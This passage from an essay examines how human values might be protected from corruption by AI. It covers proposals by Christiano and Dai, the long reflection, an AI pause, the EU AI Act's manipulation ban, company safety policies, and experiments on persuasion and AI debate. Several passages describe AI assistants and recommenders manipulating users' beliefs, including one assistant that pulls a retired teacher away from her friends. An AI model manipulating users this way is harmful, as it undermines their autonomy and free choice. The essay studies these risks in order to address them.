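Reminding the teacher to see her friends once more might help her, but it would do little about companies that profit from changing her mind, or about technology that arrives faster than anyone can think it through. More ambitious proposals would change the conditions in which people reflect, but most are only sketches. The measures that governments and companies have adopted are much narrower.

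### Letting AI do the competing

Christiano wants to separate deliberation from competition. Deliberation is the thinking, learning and discussion through which people work out what they want. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. It pushes people toward whatever beliefs help them win, and toward handing decisions to whichever AI is available first.

One proposal is for aligned AIs to compete for influence on people's behalf while the people take their time deciding what they want. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the future, and each is afraid of losing influence to the other. Each has an aligned AI that earns money, keeps its owner safe and gathers influence that could later serve almost any goal. Once Alice and Bob have decided what they want, they tell their AIs how to use the money and influence. Because the AIs do nearly all the competing,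 Alice and Bob don't need to become more ruthless or dogmatic to keep up. The plan mainly protects people from the pressure of circumstances, and it works only if the AIs can shield their owners from the fighting.

Christiano admits that persuasion doesn't fit neatly on either side of his proposed split between deliberation and competition. Alice needs to hear Bob's arguments to learn from him, but Bob can pick the ones most likely to persuade her. A commenter added that in a strange enough situation, Alice's AI won't know what she wants it to do, and finding out takes more of the deliberation that the plan was supposed to keep separate.

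Timing is difficult too. Alice and Bob might both accept fair terms while neither knows who will end up stronger. If they talk slowly while their AIs compete at full speed, one of them may be far ahead before they agree. Christiano suggests they could quickly agree not to look at the results until they settle the terms, though he calls such ideas "pretty weird".

Competition also reduces the influence of groups that make some kinds of mistakes. Christiano imagines a community whose habits of argument are so bad that it reaches insane conclusions. It would normally lose influence to people with more accurate views, but under his plan it would keep its resources.

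Dai worries that human thinking has stayed sound because of this discipline. Dai says today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to live as well as their rivals. Without that pressure, standards might drift like fashions in clothing. Christiano sees little evidence that societies backslide permanently. Dai doesn't claim to have direct evidence of permanent backsliding, but sees severe backsliding now, including among once-sensible acquaintances who became certain that an election had been stolen.

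Christiano guessed that bad deliberation would lose about 10% of the future's potential value through mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% through mistakes that are harder to avoid. Dai's guess was over 50%. Neither had data, so the figures mostly show how much they disagree. Christiano thought competition might prevent about half of the losses from the first kind of mistake. On his figures, removing competition would lose about 5% of the future's value, so his plan is worthwhile only if competition would do more damage than that by distorting what people want.

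### Keeping outside influence away

The simplest defense against manipulation is isolation. Dai noted that complete protection would mean cutting off other people as well as machines, since a friend might be passing on an AI's message. Isolation would work against targeted arguments and tempting feeds, but it would badly damage a person's moral development because she would also lose the people who could correct her. The leaders of the cult retreat also used isolation when they took the student's phone.

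Christiano suggests that whole communities, such as Alice's and Bob's, might instead deliberate apart, perhaps for a very long time, and then meet again. Members of each community could still criticize one another, but they might never notice an error they all shared. Meeting again would also be risky, because either community might have decided to manipulate the other. They could exchange detailed histories of how their views had changed, if they had some way to check that the histories were genuine.

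An AI might also protect users from the questions it asks them. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, points out that a cautious AI would need to ask people about many unfamiliar choices, and that these questions might corrupt the people asked. In a later discussion, Shah proposed that the AI hold back risky questions until it had helped people develop a theory of which ones are harmful. Dai doubted that AI would help much with such a theory unless people had already made progress in understanding philosophical reasoning. Users could also take their questions to a less cautious company.

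Dai's alternative is to repair the damage afterward. An AI that answers to idealized humans could eventually use superhuman persuasion to undo the corruption of a user's values, though the user would probably see this as another attempt at manipulation.

### Slower steps and fewer permanent decisions

Christiano hopes for a future that he calls "boring" in some ways. Technology would relieve hunger and disease, but people would put off its stranger uses. They would change themselves a little at a time, over generations, and examine each change before making the next. Moving slowly would help most with strange experiences, sudden power and sudden wealth, which are dangerous partly because they leave little time to adjust.

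Bostrom calls choosing the order of inventions *differential technological development*. It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. Dai would make philosophy among the first fields to advance.

Staged driving licenses are a modest precedent for pacing. Many places let teenagers drive late at night or with several passengers only after a period of driving in safer conditions, and studies have generally found that this reduces crashes. Officials can judge these licenses by counting crashes, but nobody has a comparable way to tell whether a person is ready for enormous power.

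It's also unclear whether AI would worsen the imbalance between technology and philosophy. Shah pointed out that technology already advances faster, so the question is whether AI would widen the gap more quickly than people would alone. Shah thinks humans are "just barely" capable of philosophy, which might leave AI more room for improvement there than in technology, but called this intuition fragile. Dai still expects AI to speed up technology more than philosophy.

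People could also limit permanent decisions. Christiano thinks the easier 10% of his expected losses would come mainly from people locking in a bad view too early. He is inclined to restrict some binding commitments that AI would make possible, although he calls such limits "paternalistic". Suppose a man asks his AI to make sure neither he nor his children ever abandon his religion. Under such a limit, the AI could help him practice and defend his faith, but it would have to leave the whole family free to change their minds.

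The law already limits how far some promises can bind people. Courts won't enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, and shoppers in the European Union usually have 14 days to cancel an online purchase. Christiano thinks totalitarianism accounts for a small part of the risk, so he wouldn't aim such limits only at dictators; voters in a democracy could also lock in a mistake.

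These limits leave people free to reconsider, but they don't make anyone want to. Bob, the conspiracy believer, could keep that freedom for the rest of his life and never use it. Some binding commitments are also valuable. Countries that give up a weapon need to know that their rivals can't quietly start building it again. A good rule would allow such promises and forbid those that stop people from reconsidering, but a permanent ban on a technology to some extent both reassures rivals and prevents reconsideration.

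### A long period of reflection

In 2018 the philosopher Will MacAskill described a *long reflection*, a period in which humanity is safe from disaster and works out what it values before doing anything irreversible. In *How long is the long reflection?*, Torges (2026) recalls that MacAskill spoke of ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, or perhaps a million. Some thinkers now take seriously the idea that it could last weeks or months, because they expect AI to do most of the reflecting.

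Torges argues that this confuses *learning*, which means coming to hold more accurate beliefs, with *becoming*, which means changing what one values. AI can greatly speed up learning but has much less power to speed up becoming. Suppose an AI simulates a man's future and reports that he would give up his desire for revenge if he became a more whole person. He now knows this but still wants revenge, and to lose that desire he would have to live through whatever changes him.

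Having an AI predict a person's choice doesn't help them. The prediction either tells them what they would have chosen anyway or causes them to choose it, in which case the AI has decided for them. Torges thinks AI should act more like a coach or friend here, whose influence people have to learn to judge.

Values can change quickly, though Torges is right that information alone often leaves them unchanged. The cult recruit changed what she lived for in a weekend. A good therapist can help someone let go of a grudge years sooner than they otherwise would, and an AI might do the same. It is harder to tell whether a quick change is good, and people may need to live with it for a while to find out.

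Waiting may lose little of the future's value. Christiano guesses that each year's delay in settling space would lose about a billionth of it, so 10,000 years of reflection would lose 0.001%, and a million years would lose 0.1%. Reducing either his or Dai's estimated losses even slightly would save far more value than the delay loses. However, Christiano's figure doesn't count people who suffer while they wait.

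A more serious limit is whether the arrangement would last. If it has a chance $h$ of breaking down each year, through war or because someone seizes control, then the chance that it survives $n$ years is

$$(1-h)^n$$

If an institution has a 0.01% chance of failing each year ($h$), its chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 37%. If $h$ is 0.1%, that chance is less than 1 in 20,000. Ten thousand years of reflection would need institutions far more stable than any people have built so far.

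Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* compares philosophy to a computer that can keep revising its answer forever. It may eventually settle on the right answer, but nobody can tell when it has, so nobody would know when to stop. Since people can't yet copy or explain this process, Dai would put layers of protection around it, either by halting technological progress or by relying on idealized humans.

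### Pausing AI development

Dai argues in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that some of the dangers may be impossible to reduce to an acceptable level without pausing AI development for several decades. Defending people from AI persuasion may require understanding what makes philosophical reasoning good, and fields such as the philosophy of mathematics have moved slowly. Linch now leans toward giving a pause higher priority too, after reports in November 2026 about how soon superhuman AI might arrive.

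A pause would affect every route that depends on more capable AI, including sudden power and engineered temptations. But it would leave today's chatbots and feeds running, and it would give a large advantage to any country that secretly kept going. Christiano calls a pause in all competition a "tall order", because it would have to stop even economic growth that could put one side ahead. Stopping only AI would be easier, but it would still change the balance of power, and those who stood to lose would resist.

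One critic worries that Dai has posed an unsolvable problem, which could justify policies with very serious downsides, such as a pause. This is a fair objection to a pause that lasts until someone has solved philosophy. A pause with a narrower goal, such as working out how to detect harmful persuasion in ordinary conversations, would at least give people a way to judge when to end it.

### What European law forbids

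The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, bans nine practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists harmful manipulation and deception first, banned since February 2025. *Article 5* covers techniques that people can't consciously perceive, as well as "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. The European Commission's *Recital 29* explains that such techniques can undermine people's autonomy and free choice.

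The ban applies only if the technique distorts someone's behavior by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission's guidelines also require a causal link. The deception does not have to be intentional, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary (2025). This matters for recommenders and chatbots that learn to manipulate people by accident.

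The law allows what the guidelines call "lawful persuasion". According to DLA Piper, an AI may appeal to both reason and emotion if it is open about its objectives and how it works. Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists cumulative effects, duration and reversibility among the factors for assessing it. Regulators could therefore consider the combined effect of years of small nudges.

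Even so, the ban would probably miss the retired teacher's case. Her assistant used no hidden signals and told no lies. She says she has never been happier, and the people whose values have changed most thoroughly are the least likely to complain. A change in values doesn't count as a harm by itself, so someone would have to show that losing touch with her friends had seriously hurt her.

The EU's separate rules for general AI models became enforceable only recently, on August 2, 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 staff.

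The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act would ban ten specific design tricks, according to a leaked draft described in Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026). They include fake notifications and free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions. Such rules are easier to apply than a general ban on manipulation, because an inspector can check whether a notification is fake. But they mostly protect people's time and money, and designers can invent tricks that the list doesn't cover.

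### What the companies have promised

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangerous capabilities in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through investigations of misuse, limits on political campaigning, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability levels that call for extra safeguards. The new level covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations.

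Anthropic addresses manipulation mainly in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. The constitution allows Claude to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, that is a sign that something has gone wrong.

A capability threshold can make a company hold back a very dangerous model, but it might not detect small effects spread over thousands of ordinary conversations. Guidelines apply to every conversation, but they work only if the model follows them. Anthropic's disclosure test should catch a hidden agenda, but it may miss an assistant that sincerely believes it is helping. Companies can also revise their own rules, as OpenAI did, and they have a commercial reason to keep flattering customers who enjoy it.

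### Slower machines and better-armed listeners

In Hackenburg's experiment, limiting AI to roughly human speed and message length erased its lead over coached debaters. A company or regulator could easily check such a limit without deciding which arguments are manipulative. But an AI that only matches elite debaters could still do a lot of harm by talking to millions of people. Customers in a hurry might also switch to a faster competitor.

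Another approach is to teach people to recognize manipulation techniques. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues tested short videos explaining common ones, such as scapegoating and false choices between two extremes. In a trial on YouTube with more than 22,000 people, the videos improved viewers' ability to recognize the techniques by about 5%. The gain is small, but the videos are cheap and can reach a very large audience. They would help less against an AI that presents only the true facts and good arguments that favor one side, because it would not need those techniques.

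AI can also check claims for people, with mixed results. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed people news headlines along with ChatGPT's assessment of them. ChatGPT correctly identified most of the false headlines, but on average people got no better at telling true from false. When it wrongly labeled a true headline false, people believed the headline less, so trusting an AI checker too much can introduce new errors.

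Tools that leave more of the reasoning to the person look more promising. Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether arguments were logically valid. Participants did better when an AI asked a question that pointed toward the flaw than when it explained the flaw. The teacher's assistant could use this method, for example by asking whether an argument for seeing less of her family would also apply to her friends.

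Two AIs can also argue against each other. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, human judges answered questions about stories they couldn't read, while two AI models that had read them defended opposite answers. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. The models could support their answers with quotations that the judges knew were genuine. No source text can settle what the teacher owes her family, but a debate would make it harder for one side's best points to go unanswered.

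Each of these trials tested how well people judged particular claims or arguments, usually within a day. None followed people long enough to show whether a tool protected their values.

| Route to corruption | Most relevant protections | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Strange experiences | Gradual introduction, time before acting | Nobody can test whether a person is ready |
| Drugs and brain stimulation | Gradual introduction, reversible treatment | A person may approve of whichever state she is in |
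| Pressure of circumstances | Separating deliberation from competition | Some pressure corrects mistakes |
| Power | Pacing, limits on permanent commitments | The people who enforce the limits need power themselves |
| Wealth and abundance | Gradual introduction, long reflection | Neither replaces the need for other people |
| Engineered temptations | Bans on design tricks, self-imposed limits | People may come to endorse the habit |
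| Persuasive AI arguments | Isolation, speed limits, opposing AI | Moral errors are hard to check, and isolation also blocks good arguments |
| Well-meaning AI that misleads reflection | Model guidelines, questions instead of verdicts | Nobody can yet measure whether reflection went well |
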